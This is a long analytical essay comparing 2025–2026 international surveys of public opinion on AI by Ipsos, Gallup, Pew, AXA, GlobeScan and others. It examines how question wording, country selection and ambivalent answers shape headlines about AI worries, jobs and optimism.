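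That share kept rising slightly, to 56% in 2025. Stanford HAI reports a bigger rise, from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, using data from the same survey. It added results from China, but these explain only part of the difference. Stanford HAI puts China nine points above its 2021 level of 78%, or at about 87%. Adding one country with that score to the other 30 would raise the average to only about 57%. By Ipsos' own figures, the share across the 30 countries rose by between one and two points.

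The 2026 results suggest that the improvement has stopped. The share of people seeing more benefits than drawbacks fell in 17 of 28 countries with comparable figures. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if opinion had not changed anywhere, chance alone would produce 17 or more falls about one time in six. The size of the falls matters more. In Britain, the share seeing more benefits fell by five points, and the share who were excited fell by eight points in a single year, which is more than sampling error would normally produce.

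The share of Britons who say AI has profoundly changed their daily lives was 33% in late 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 34% in 2023 and 35% in the latest survey. It has hardly changed even though AI use has become routine for about half the public. Ipsos notes how low the latest figure is and suggests that the British may feel AI has not lived up to the hype, but the figure doesn't show that they have been disappointed since 2023. People may interpret "profoundly" strictly, or they may answer according to their general opinion of AI without considering how their lives have changed.

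A single year's change in one country can also mislead. Stanford HAI highlights India as the country where nervousness rose most between 2024 and 2025, by 14 points, from 51% to 65%. But it was 58% in 2023, so the 2024 figure may have been unusually low. From 2023 to 2025, nervousness rose seven points.

### Jobs, trust and the environment

Respondents to the AI Monitor are more hopeful about their own jobs than about their country's job market. In 2025, an average of 31% thought AI would improve their country's job market and 35% thought it would make it worse. Asked about their own job, 38% expected it to improve and only 16% expected it to get worse. Public First found a similar gap between Americans' hopes for themselves and for society. The job market consists of people's own jobs, so the two expectations can't both be right for long, unless those who expect a worse market are thinking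 of young people who have yet to find work, as some may be.

In 2026, people in the English-speaking countries were especially pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. In Britain, Ipsos found that 14% expected AI to improve the job market over the next three to five years and 56% expected it to harm it, while 18% thought AI would improve the economy. In New Zealand, Ipsos found that 58% expected AI to make the job market worse and 20% expected it to improve the economy. Ipsos reported in 2025 that the countries where people were most excited about AI tended to be those where the most people expected it to help the economy.

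Across the 32 countries, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time at work in the past year, which Ipsos rounds up to "two-thirds". The share was 70% among people with high incomes and 54% among those with low incomes. It was 45% in Britain and 57% in New Zealand. A roughly equal share of people in New Zealand expected AI to damage the job market, so a worker there could easily have said both.

In 2023, 36% of workers thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years. The figure was 36% again in 2024 and 37% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and 35% in 2026, so it barely changed while AI became far more capable. Only 22% of workers in Britain and 23% in New Zealand expected AI to replace them, though people in both countries were very pessimistic about the job market.

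Trust varies between countries about as much as excitement does. In 2025 an average of 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, but national figures ranged from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. An average of 54% also trusted AI not to discriminate against any group, while only 45% trusted other people not to. Yet in 2026, 63% of respondents said they used AI tools they didn't fully trust, and even in Britain, where people are more cautious about AI, half did.

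In 2026 Ipsos also asked whether the potential benefits of AI for society outweigh its environmental costs. On average 49% said they did and a little under 40% disagreed. Ipsos reports this under a heading that people see AI's benefits as greater than its environmental cost, but only a plurality did. In Britain, 49% thought the benefits were *not* worth the environmental costs, according to Ipsos's British article, and in New Zealand only 35% thought the benefits were greater. The wording may also favour AI slightly, because it compares "potential" benefits, which people can imagine as large as they like, with costs that data centres already impose.

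## Surveys that rank AI against crime, prices, war and climate

Ipsos's AI Monitor asks only about AI, so its results can't show whether people who are nervous about AI products worry more about them than about burglary or food prices. That takes a survey that asks people to choose among issues, as Public First's did. Several pollsters run such surveys. In 2026, AI ranked first among a group of experts but didn't appear in the best-known ranking, which didn't include it as an option.

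### What Worries the World

Ipsos has run *What Worries the World* every month for over a decade. The survey asks respondents "Which three of the following topics do you find the most worrying" in their own country. For the June 2026 wave, Ipsos interviewed 22,032 adults in 30 countries online between 22 May and 5 June, finishing ten days before Politico published Public First's results. Crime and inflation led with 32% each, followed by unemployment and poverty with 29% each, and corruption with 28%.

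Neither AI nor any other technology is on the list. The Japanese edition of the July report, Ipsos' *世界が懸念していること* (2026), gives the scores for all 18 topics. The same five led, though inflation had fallen to 30%. After them came healthcare (24%), taxes and immigration control (17% each), education (15%), climate change (14%), moral decline and military conflict (11% each), extremism (10%), social programmes (8%), terrorism and threats to the environment (7% each), and access to credit and coronavirus (2% each). Ipsos asked the same question in the newest wave, in November 2026, and the national results it highlights all concern topics from the July list. For example, 54% of Canadians were worried about inflation and 58% of Chileans about unemployment.

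Articles based on this series therefore aren't evidence that people care little about AI. Coronavirus shows how much a missing option can matter. Ipsos can't have offered it before 2020, and it has since spent 18 months as the world's top worry. Ipsos still lists it six years later, though only 2% of people choose it.

Pollsters have good reason to change such a list rarely, because a new topic would have to take nearly all its support from the old ones, which would disturb trends that go back ten years. In July the 18 scores added up to 293%, out of a possible 300% if everyone had made three choices.

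Some people who worry about AI may be choosing unemployment instead. The share choosing unemployment rose by seven points in a year in both Britain and the United States, to 22% and 19%, and by eight points in Singapore, to 55%. But it fell by nine points in Indonesia, and the 30-country average rose by only one point. As with the ONS figures on employment, attributing any of the British and American increases to AI is a guess.

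The scores also change quickly with the news. Ipsos found that 19% of people were worried about military conflict in April, in the early weeks of the war in Iran, and 11% in July. In France, the share worried about climate change rose by 14 points in one month, to 33%, after a heatwave. Ipsos also reported that worry about immigration in Spain rose from 28% in July to 39% in August. Public First has results for only one point in 2026, so if AI finished close to another issue, a survey a month earlier or later could have reversed their order.

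A worry can also rank first overall without ranking first in most countries. Crime led the July average but came first in only nine of the 30 countries. Inflation led in seven, counting a tie in Ireland, and unemployment and corruption led in four each. In a separate Ipsos study of 32 countries, covered in Euronews' *¿Qué preocupa más al mundo en 2026?* (2026), the cost of living was the main worry for the fifth year in a row.

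### Gallup's open-ended question

Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) asked people in 107 countries an open-ended question: "According to you, what is the most important problem your country is facing ..." Respondents answered in their own words, so no preset list could exclude AI. Gallup added the question to its World Poll in 2025 and collected the answers between March and October of that year. It interviewed probability samples of about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each country, by telephone or face to face, so unlike Ipsos it also reached people who are never online.

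The economy had a median of 23% and came first or joint first in 71 of the 107 countries. Politics and government came after the economy and work, with 8%, followed by safety and security with 7%. Four categories had 3% each, including health and a combined category for the environment and climate change. Education had 2%, and immigration and infrastructure had 1% each.

Some mentions of AI may be among the answers that Gallup left uncategorised. In the United States and Canada, a median of 16% named a problem that fitted none of the 12 categories.

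Gallup's regular American survey has finer categories, including one for the "advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than half a percent of Americans mentioned it in the survey of 1–19 July 2026 (Gallup, 2026), and no more than 1% did in any of the six other surveys shown alongside, even though respondents could name more than one problem. Yet in the same year 40% of Americans told Public First that AI would make society worse. Evidently many Americans expect harm from AI but don't think of it when asked about the country's problems.

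Gallup's *Economic Anxiety Is a Global Problem* argues that open-ended questions show what is "breaking into a nation's collective psyche". By that standard, AI had not done so in most of the world in 2025, or in the United States by July 2026.

This is a harsh standard, though, because the 107-country survey counted only one problem per person. An issue that everybody ranked second would have scored zero. Climate change and all other environmental problems together got only 3%, but few people would conclude from this that the public doesn't care about the climate. A national emergency can also draw answers away from other problems. In Ukraine 83% named safety and security, as did 71% in Israel, and no other problem reached 10% in either country. The word "currently" in the question also lowers AI's share, since many of the harms people expect from AI have yet to happen.

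### What "ahead of immigration" is worth

In Gallup's survey of 107 countries, the median share of people who named immigration as the main national problem was 1%, so in at least half of the countries hardly anyone named it. An issue that 2% of people named in every country would have ranked higher. "Ahead of immigration" worldwide is therefore a much weaker claim than it seems to readers in London or Amsterdam, where immigration is one of the biggest political issues.

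Immigration is a common concern in some countries. Gallup found that 21% named it in the United Kingdom, 13% in the Netherlands and Cyprus, and 12% in Portugal and Malta. The size of the immigrant population explains little of the variation between countries. The United States, Sweden and Norway have about the same share of foreign-born residents as the United Kingdom but much less concern, and Gallup attributes the differences to politics, history and the media.

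Ipsos, which lets people pick three topics, gets higher figures but finds the same divide. In July 2026 an average of 17% across countries chose immigration control, which tied with taxes for seventh place. This was about the mean for the 18 topics. In Britain 42% chose it, compared with 2% in South Korea and 1% in Brazil. The average across countries was the same as a year earlier, although the share had risen by 20 points in South Africa and fallen by 23 in Chile.

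The Ipsos survey covers 13 of Public First's 15 countries, all except Nigeria and Vietnam. The table gives the 13 countries' Ipsos scores for July 2026 and an average for those countries only.

| Country | Immigration control | Crime and violence | Inflation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 42% | 26% | 32% | 22% |
| South Africa | 32% | 44% | 18% | 67% |
| Germany | 29% | 27% | 28% | 15% |
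| France | 25% | 41% | 33% | 9% |
| Canada | 22% | 21% | 48% | 26% |
| Japan | 21% | 22% | 32% | 15% |
| Poland | 21% | 11% | 24% | 23% |
| United States | 15% | 23% | 46% | 19% |
| Singapore | 14% | 8% | 60% | 55% |
| India | 7% | 25% | 22% | 45% |
| Mexico | 4% | 55% | 30% | 35% |
| Indonesia | 2% | 19% | 29% | 49% |
| Brazil | 1% | 43% | 24% | 19% |
| *Average of the 13* | *18%* | *28%* | *33%* | *31%* |

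In these countries, immigration draws little more than half as much concern as inflation, so another issue needs much less support to overtake it. Immigration averages 24% in the eight advanced economies but only 9% in the five emerging ones, and below 4% in the emerging economies without South Africa. AI would easily rank above immigration in Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico even if few people there worried about AI, and those countries lower immigration's share in any combined figure.

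The claim still has some substance, however. Immigration scored above 20% in seven of the 13 countries, so it would be striking if AI scored higher than immigration in Germany or Britain. This is quite possible, since Britain is the only one of the 13 where immigration scored more than a third. Confirming it would require Public First's national figures, which are unreported.

Geopolitical rivalry and energy, the other two issues Public First compared with AI, are also easy to outrank. Only 11% of people in the Ipsos survey chose military conflict, the closest item on its list to geopolitical rivalry. Energy isn't on that list, but no more than 1% of people named it as a problem in any of the seven American surveys that Gallup prints side by side. Outranking inflation, crime or unemployment would be far stronger evidence that AI had become a leading worry.

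An average is also a poor measure of how much an issue matters in politics. In June, Ipsos found that 82% of supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, were worried about immigration, compared with 6% of Green supporters. An issue like that can decide votes and build parties. AI could worry more people than immigration does and still influence elections less, if no large group cares about it as much as Reform's supporters care about immigration.

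### AXA: first among experts, second among the public

Ipsos and Gallup asked people about current issues in their own countries. Surveys of emerging or global risks use different lists, and AI ranks much higher as a concern in one of these surveys.

Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026*, published on 15 October 2026, presents the 13th edition of its yearly survey of thousands of risk experts and members of the public for the French insurer AXA. The experts ranked "AI and big data" as the top emerging risk for the first time. Climate change came second, followed by geopolitical instability, cyber risks and energy risks. The public ranked AI second, behind climate change, which came first in every age group.

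Both groups ranked AI much higher than a year earlier, when it was fourth among the experts and seventh among the public. Ranks can exaggerate a change, because when several risks have almost the same score, a few points can move one of them from seventh to second. But both groups moved in the same direction, and Public First's American respondents also became more pessimistic about AI between 2025 and 2026, so concern probably did rise.

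Of these surveys, the public's ranking most closely matches Public First's finding. In both, people thinking about the future put AI near the top. The experts also ranked AI above energy and geopolitics, two of the three issues that ranked below AI in Public First's survey.

AXA's categories raise AI's ranking somewhat, because someone who objects to companies collecting personal data but has no opinion on chatbots could well choose "AI and big data". The focus on emerging risks matters more. Burglary and hospital waiting lists are long-standing problems, and the experts' top ten has no category for crime, healthcare or immigration, although it includes macroeconomic risks in ninth place. AI's second place among the public therefore shows that people see it as one of the main new dangers, but they may still worry more about their bills.

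AXA has some commercial interest in the results, since it uses the report to argue that people need new kinds of insurance. That might lead it to stress new risks in general, but gives it no obvious reason to want AI to rank above climate change.

Among the experts who ranked AI as a top risk, 54% considered it rapidly emerging, and 9% thought public authorities were well prepared for it, compared with only 3% in Europe. These percentages exclude the experts who didn't choose AI, who may well be less worried about it.

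### GlobeScan: war, climate change and extreme poverty

The research consultancy GlobeScan surveyed 33 countries and territories, including all 15 in Public First's survey. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty Emerge as the Public’s Most Urgent Global Threats* uses two questions. People first rated each item in a list of "possible global problems" on a four-point scale from "very serious" to "not at all serious". GlobeScan then asked, "And which of these global problems do you think are most important to address?"

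The second question matters because many people call every problem on a list very serious. GlobeScan found that respondents rated public health risks, poor governance and various environmental problems as serious but did not put them among the most urgent. Only war and conflict, climate change and extreme poverty scored high on both questions. All three came near the top in every region, though war tended to rank first in Europe, climate change in parts of Asia-Pacific, and poverty in North America and in many African, Latin American and Middle Eastern countries.

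GlobeScan's article doesn't mention AI. Either AI wasn't one of the problems people could choose, or it ranked below the top three. A ranking below the top three would still be consistent with Public First's result, because war and climate change are among the issues most likely to have ranked above AI in that survey too.

### Ipsos on threats to security

Ipsos (2026) published the newest of these surveys, the *World Affairs & Security Report*, on 24 November. It covers 30 countries. Disinformation ranks first, with 77% seeing it as a real threat, followed by hacking for fraud or espionage at 76%. Ipsos also found that 66% believe an AI-based defence system could become a threat to humanity, and it describes the fear of such a system escaping human control as one of the fastest-growing in the survey.

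Two-thirds is twice AI's share in Public First's survey, but the figures measure different things. Respondents judged each threat separately and could agree with all of them. In addition, 81% said that the world had become more dangerous in the past year, and this pessimism probably raised the scores for most threats. Someone might also accept that a system "could" become a threat one day and never think about it again.

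The item also covers only military systems that escape control, so it leaves out people who worry about losing their job to AI or about their children relying on chatbots for homework. Others may have expressed a fear of AI through the items on disinformation or hacking, since AI makes both easier. Pew Research Center's *International Opinion on Global Threats* has the same problem. In that 2025 survey of 25 countries, false information was also among the leading threats, along with the global economy and terrorism, while concern about climate change and infectious diseases had declined. AI was not among the threats Pew highlighted, but a respondent who had just seen a deepfake of a politician could have had AI in mind when answering about false information.

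### Why war and climate change move up and down

The ranks of war and climate change depend heavily on the question asked. In Ipsos's *What Worries the World*, climate change was tenth in July 2026 and military conflict tied for eleventh. Both were in GlobeScan's top three, and climate change ranked first among the public in AXA's survey. People in Brazil or Mexico can regard war as the world's worst problem and still say, correctly, that it isn't one of their own country's problems. The Ipsos average also combines very different national results. In May, 34% of Poles were worried about military conflict, compared with 2% of Peruvians.

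Questions about the world or the future, such as those in the Public First and AXA surveys, probably raise AI's ranking in the same way, because its best-known dangers are global and most are still in the future. The two surveys in which AI ranked high also included it in their list of options, which the table shows is unusual.

| Survey | Time | Scope | Form of question | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
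| Public First, June 2026 | Next five years | Not specified in coverage | Choice of top concerns | Just over a third chose it, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry |
| Ipsos, *What Worries the World*, 2026 | Now | Own country | Pick three from a list of 18 | Not on the list |
| Gallup, 107 countries, 2025 | Now | Own country | Open-ended, one problem | No category of its own |
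| Gallup, United States, July 2026 | Now | Own country | Open-ended, several problems allowed | Under 0.5% for computers and technology |
| Ipsos for AXA, 2026 | Future | Emerging risks in general | Ranking of risks | First among experts, second among the public |
| GlobeScan, 33 countries and territories | No set period | World | Rate each problem, then choose the most important | Not mentioned; top three were war, climate change and extreme poverty |
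| Ipsos, *World Affairs & Security Report*, 2026 | Mostly the near future | Mostly the world | Judge each threat separately | 66% for an AI-based defence system, behind disinformation and hacking |

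## Pew and Gallup: two surveys of 37 countries with contrasting headlines

Surveys that rank AI against crime or war measure how much attention people give it, but not what they expect it to do. Pew and Gallup each published a 37-country survey in September 2026 that did cover expectations. One survey's title was about job losses and the other's was about optimism.

The two reports' summaries differ much less than their titles. Lippert and three colleagues at Pew describe "a mix of concern and excitement about AI", and use the word "pessimism" only for AI's effects on jobs and economic inequality. Diego-Rosell reports for Gallup that optimism outweighs concern, but adds that Western countries "express high levels of worry".

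### Whom Pew interviewed

For its main international survey of 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May, or about 1,170 per country. Pew surveys Americans separately, and adding the United States brings the total to 37, so the AI report is very probably based on these interviews. The list includes 14 of Public First's 15 countries, all except Vietnam. It also includes Bangladesh, Ghana, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Sri Lanka, none of which Ipsos polled for its 2025 AI Monitor.

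Pew designs these surveys to represent all adults in a country, including those who are never online. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) describes the previous year's survey. Interviewers telephoned people in Canada, Japan, South Korea and ten European countries. They interviewed people in person in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye. Australians answered through a probability-based panel.

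Gallup and Langer Research Associates directed face-to-face interviews for the 2026 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. Because Gallup helped collect some of Pew's data, careless fieldwork by either organisation is unlikely to explain the contrast.

The American interviews came later, between 22 and 28 June. Pew Research Center (2026) questioned 3,488 adults from its own probability-based panel, mostly online, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

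### What Pew found about jobs and inequality

Pew asked Americans whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country "over the next 20 years". Seventy-one per cent said fewer, 5% said more, 10% expected little difference and 14% chose "not sure". Two years earlier, 64% had said fewer.

TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the same 71% and ranks the United States third among the most pessimistic countries. Horváth's *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, reports that half of Hungarians expected AI to eliminate jobs. Both figures fit the pattern that Southern describes in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026), where people in high-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs than people in middle-income ones.

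The question covers only the number of jobs, not whether the remaining jobs will be better or worse, whether the respondent's own job is at risk, or whether a drop in the number of jobs would be bad. In a country with a shrinking workforce, some people might welcome fewer jobs.

People can also expect AI to do good while increasing inequality. In the same June survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans whether AI would increase or decrease the gap between rich and poor countries. Fifty-one per cent said increase, 7% said decrease, 16% expected little difference and 25% weren't sure. A respondent who believes that AI will raise incomes by a tenth in Ghana and by a half in the United States should answer that the gap will increase, although she expects both countries to become richer.

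### What Gallup counted

Gallup produced its survey with Microsoft. GZERO Media's *Why the world is more optimistic about AI than the US* (2026) calls it a "Gallup-Microsoft survey", and *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026), a story by the Spanish news agency EFE published in ABC Color, also credits both. Microsoft sells AI products and gains if people seem to like them, whereas Pew's main funder is a charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts. A sponsor's interest can affect which questions a pollster asks and which result goes into the title, even when the interviews are sound. Gallup did not hide the unwelcome result, since its own summary mentions the worry in Western countries.

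The coverage of Gallup's survey gives three counts of countries, all of which appear in Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*:

- In 34 of the 37 countries, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones.
- In 25 countries, a majority of adults who were aware of AI said it would improve their daily lives.
- In 18 countries, a majority said it would have a positive impact on their country.

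The first count, 34, required only that positive feelings outnumber negative ones, while the 25 and the 18 required a majority. The drop from 34 to 25 may therefore reflect the stricter threshold more than a difference in opinion.

The drop from 25 to 18 is more informative because both counts require a majority. In at least seven countries, most of those who answered expected AI to improve their own lives, but no majority expected it to improve the country. Public First found the same difference among Americans.

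Gallup found that majorities expected AI to benefit their country in 18 of the 37 countries, just under half. The other 19 didn't necessarily have majorities expecting harm, because some people will have been undecided or expected no effect. Still, Gallup's results are much closer to Pew's than the titles suggest.

ABC Color reports the 34 of 37 countries as 92% of the countries surveyed, which is correct but easy to misread as 92% of people. The percentage counts each country equally, regardless of population.

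### Expecting fewer jobs without dreading AI

The two surveys' findings are compatible partly because one person can give both answers. Pew would count the bookkeeper in Kraków among the people who expect job losses, and Gallup would record her positive feelings.

Pew asked the same 3,488 Americans how AI would affect jobs and how it made them feel. While 71% expected fewer jobs, only 52% were more concerned than excited, so at least 19% expected job losses without being mainly concerned about AI. The true share is probably higher, because some of those who were mainly concerned will have had other reasons, such as deepfakes or their children's safety.

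This overlap comes from one of the most pessimistic countries in Pew's survey. In countries where fewer people are worried, a larger share could expect job losses and still like AI.

The United States is also the clearest case where the two organisations agree, despite the contrasting titles of their surveys. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes Americans in Gallup's survey as keen users who fear for the future. In Pew's survey, Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and expected fewer jobs.

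### The people in the middle

In its question about feelings, Pew asks how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Respondents can say they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew varies the order of the first two answers between respondents and always puts "equally" last.

Ambivalent people are a large group in Pew's results, but they don't show up in a count like Gallup's, which compares positive feelings with negative ones. They either have to choose a side or, if the question offers a middle answer, are left out of the comparison.

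Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries shows how large the group is. The table lists 14 of the countries, ordered by the share of people who were mainly concerned, highest first. The second column shows the share who had heard or read a lot about AI.

| Country, 2025 | Heard a lot | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 47% | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Italy | 45% | 50% | 37% | 12% |
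| Australia | 44% | 49% | 38% | 13% |
| Brazil | 22% | 48% | 37% | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 41% | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| France | 52% | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Indonesia | 18% | 32% | 49% | 14% |
| Kenya | 12% | 31% | 43% | 17% |
| Germany | 51% | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 53% | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 17% | 24% | 36% | 20% |
| Israel | 36% | 21% | 34% | 29% |
| India | 14% | 19% | 39% | 16% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% | 61% | 22% |

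According to Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, "equally concerned and excited" was the most common answer in 15 of the 25 countries, and "more excited" was in none. The "equally" answer had the highest printed percentage in 18 countries, but Pew presumably left out three where the lead was too small to be sure of.

These figures can support contrasting headlines. People who were mainly concerned outnumbered those who were mainly excited in 23 of the 25 countries, all except Israel and South Korea. But people who were at least as excited as concerned outnumbered the mainly concerned in 22 of the 25, all except the United States, Italy and Brazil. Both counts come from the same answers, and the second resembles Gallup's 34 out of 37.

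Suppose Pew had removed the middle answer in 2025 and made everyone choose. Excitement would have led in only two countries if the people in the middle had split evenly, in 15 if three-quarters of them had chosen excitement, and in 22 only if all of them had. The middle answer could therefore explain much of the contrast between the two organisations' results, but only if ambivalent people lean strongly towards the positive when pressed.

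Differences in question wording might affect the answers. Pew asks about the *increased* use of AI, and someone who is happy with the AI she has may be uneasy about getting more of it. If asked about AI in general, she could answer based on what she already uses. Ipsos asks people whether they agree with a statement about excitement, without having them weigh excitement against concern. In 2025, 80% of Indonesians agreed with that statement, while Pew found that only 14% were more excited than concerned.

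### People who know little about AI

Many people have feelings about AI without knowing much about it. In the median country in Pew's 2025 survey, 14% of adults had heard nothing about AI, compared with 49% in Kenya, 43% in Indonesia and 35% in India. Poushter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between a country's GDP per person and the share of its adults who had heard a lot about AI, which is very strong for data of this kind.

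Some people who had heard nothing about AI still said how it made them feel. In Indonesia, 95% of adults gave one of Pew's three answers, so at least 38% must have heard nothing about AI and still described their feelings about its spread. In Kenya the minimum was 40%. For such people, "equally concerned and excited" is a safe reply to a stranger at the door, and it may not express any opinion. A larger share of Indians, 26%, gave none of the three answers, which is one reason both concern and excitement look low there.

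Gallup handled this differently when it asked whether AI would improve daily life. Its count of 25 countries covers only adults who were aware of AI, which makes sense because people can't say much about the effects of something they have never heard of. But a majority of aware adults may be a small minority of all adults. In 2025, 48% of Kenyans had heard at least a little about AI. If 60% of them expected it to improve their lives, that would be only 29% of all adults in Kenya.

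Leaving out people who are unaware of AI probably also makes the results more positive. People with less education and those who use the internet less are the least likely to have heard of AI, and in most of the countries Pew surveyed, they were more likely than others to be mainly concerned about it.

### Do people who use AI more feel more hopeful?

Gallup's survey also measured use and found that, on average, 57% of respondents had never used AI, according to ABC Color. Use varied widely between countries, which explains how journalists could describe the same survey so differently. EFE reported optimism among people who had mostly never tried the technology, which fits countries where AI is still rare. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *Опрос Gallup показал разрыв между массовым использованием ИИ и страхом*, reported a gap between mass use and fear of the consequences, which fits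 richer countries where many people use AI every day.

Gault reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". This pattern compares countries, so it doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it. Within each country, people who use AI more may be less fearful.

Suppose that 70% of adults in country A use AI, and that 40% of users and 20% of non-users are hopeful. Then 34% of all adults there are hopeful. In country B, only 20% of adults use AI, but 80% of users and 60% of non-users are hopeful, which makes 64% overall. Users are more hopeful than non-users by 20 points in both countries, yet far fewer adults are hopeful in country A, where more people use AI. Something other than use must account for the difference, such as wages, trust in government or what people see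 in the news.

Pew's 2025 results suggest that real countries fit this pattern. People who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Younger adults also tended to be more enthusiastic. In Israel, for example, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned, compared with 15% of those aged 50 and over. Constant internet use isn't the same as AI use, but the two are surely correlated.

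Comparing the 25 countries with each other gives a different result. Countries where more people had heard a lot about AI tended to have a slightly larger share who were mainly concerned (a correlation of about 0.36). Awareness had almost no relationship with the share who were mainly excited (a correlation of about −0.12). Both correlations are based on few countries, and the first could have arisen by chance.

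Even within a country, finding that heavy users are more hopeful wouldn't prove that using AI made them so. People who already like AI are more likely to start using it, and those who try it and dislike it may stop. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after they started using AI.

The label "West" is also too broad, at least for the feelings Pew measured in 2025. The United States, Australia, Canada, Italy and Greece were among the most concerned countries. But only 29% of Germans and 31% of Swedes were mainly concerned, about the same share as in Kenya. South Korea, which is richer than Greece, was the least concerned country.

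### What changed between 2025 and 2026

Pew's 2025 international report covered awareness of AI, feelings about it and trust in regulators, and its title was about concern. The title of the 2026 report was about job losses. Because the two reports differ in subject, the change in title doesn't show that people had begun to fear unemployment in the meantime.

The medians for the two years aren't comparable either. Pew's list for spring 2026 includes all 24 countries outside the United States that it surveyed in 2025, plus 12 others: Bangladesh, Chile, Colombia, Ghana, Malaysia, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Thailand, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem, which Pew counts as one. All the additions except Chile and Singapore are middle-income. Because people in poorer countries have generally heard less about AI, adding these countries could lower the median for awareness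 even if awareness had risen everywhere.

Results for individual countries are a better guide. Lippert and colleagues report growing awareness, and growing concern "in some places". One of these is Hungary, where Horváth reports that the share of people who were worried rose from 33% in 2025. In the United States, where the wording was identical in both years, the share who were more concerned than excited went from 50% to 52%, and the share who were more excited went from 10% to 9%. Changes that small could easily come from sampling error.

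Young people's views may have changed more, as Horváth writes that concern was growing among them in many countries. In 2025, older adults were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of the 25 countries, so a rise among the young would narrow the usual gap. It would also weaken the idea that the public will grow more comfortable with AI as a generation raised on it replaces an older one.

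### What the differences in method don't explain

The table below sets out the main differences between the two surveys.

| | Pew | Gallup |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 17 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Funder or partner | The Pew Charitable Trusts | Microsoft |
| Result in the title | More people expect job losses than job growth | Optimism is widespread |
| Mixed feelings | A separate answer, "equally concerned and excited" | Not part of the comparison between positive and negative |
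| Expected effects | Jobs and economic inequality | Daily life and the respondent's country |
| United States | 71% expect fewer jobs; 52% more concerned than excited | Frequent use alongside fear for the future |

These differences make the titles compatible, but they don't fully explain the gap between the results. Even if every ambivalent person had chosen the positive side, which is unlikely, excitement would have led in 88% of Pew's countries in 2025, compared with Gallup's 92%.

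The headlines may differ partly because Pew and Gallup surveyed different sets of countries, but the choice of countries would have had a limited effect on Pew's measure. In 2025 the median share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the 16 high-income countries and 31% in the nine middle-income ones. The median share who were mainly excited was about 16% in both groups. Replacing a few rich countries with poorer ones would therefore have reduced concern somewhat without adding much excitement.

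Income is also hard to separate from interview method. Pew interviewed people in person in all nine middle-income countries but in only one high-income country, Israel. Some respondents may give a stranger in their home a more polite answer than they would type on a screen. Americans and Australians, who mostly answer Pew without an interviewer, were among the three most concerned publics, but Italians, who were interviewed by telephone, were just as concerned.

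Brazil is the hardest country to fit into these explanations. In Pew's 2025 survey, 48% of Brazilians were mainly concerned and 10% mainly excited, almost the same as in the United States. A year later, Public First found Brazil to be one of the most positive countries about AI's effect on society. Brazilians may have become more hopeful, or they may expect AI to be good for society while disliking its spread into their own lives, which would reverse the American pattern. Differences between the samples could also explain some of the gap. Pew's interviewers found that 30% of Brazilians had heard nothing about AI, and Public First would have missed many of them if it surveyed people online.

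## American and British opinion during 2026

Public First had finished interviewing by the middle of June 2026, three months before a series of public warnings about AI. One came from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month. If the warnings alarmed many people, Public First's results were out of date by the autumn. Pew had also finished its 2026 interviews abroad by then. National pollsters in the United States and Britain ask about AI much more often, so their results are the best evidence of any change in opinion.

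Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI is rare because most surveys capture only a single moment. Frequent polls therefore don't necessarily show a trend. A comparison is safe when the same organisation has asked the same question twice, which rules out many of the comparisons readers might draw from headlines.

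### Americans from February to July

The Annenberg Public Policy Center has the best measurement of change in the first half of the year. It surveyed 1,330 American adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Because the two groups were mostly the same people, differences in who responded can't explain much of any change.

In the first wave, 41.9% of Americans said AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years would be negative, compared with 39.5% in the second. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 7.2 points to a rise of 2.4, so a small rise is possible but a large one is very unlikely. The share expecting a positive impact went from 17% to 18%. Americans therefore don't seem to have become more pessimistic about AI in the months around Public First's survey.

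The share of Americans opposing the construction of new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, an increase with a confidence interval of 7 to 17 points. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Expectations of AI stayed about the same over this period, so protests against data centres are poor evidence that people have become more afraid of AI itself.

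*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which Pew published on 17 June, describes a survey of 5,119 adults that Pew carried out between 17 and 23 February. Four in ten expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, which is close to Annenberg's result from the same season. Fewer (31%) expected a negative impact on their own lives, and about a quarter expected a positive one.

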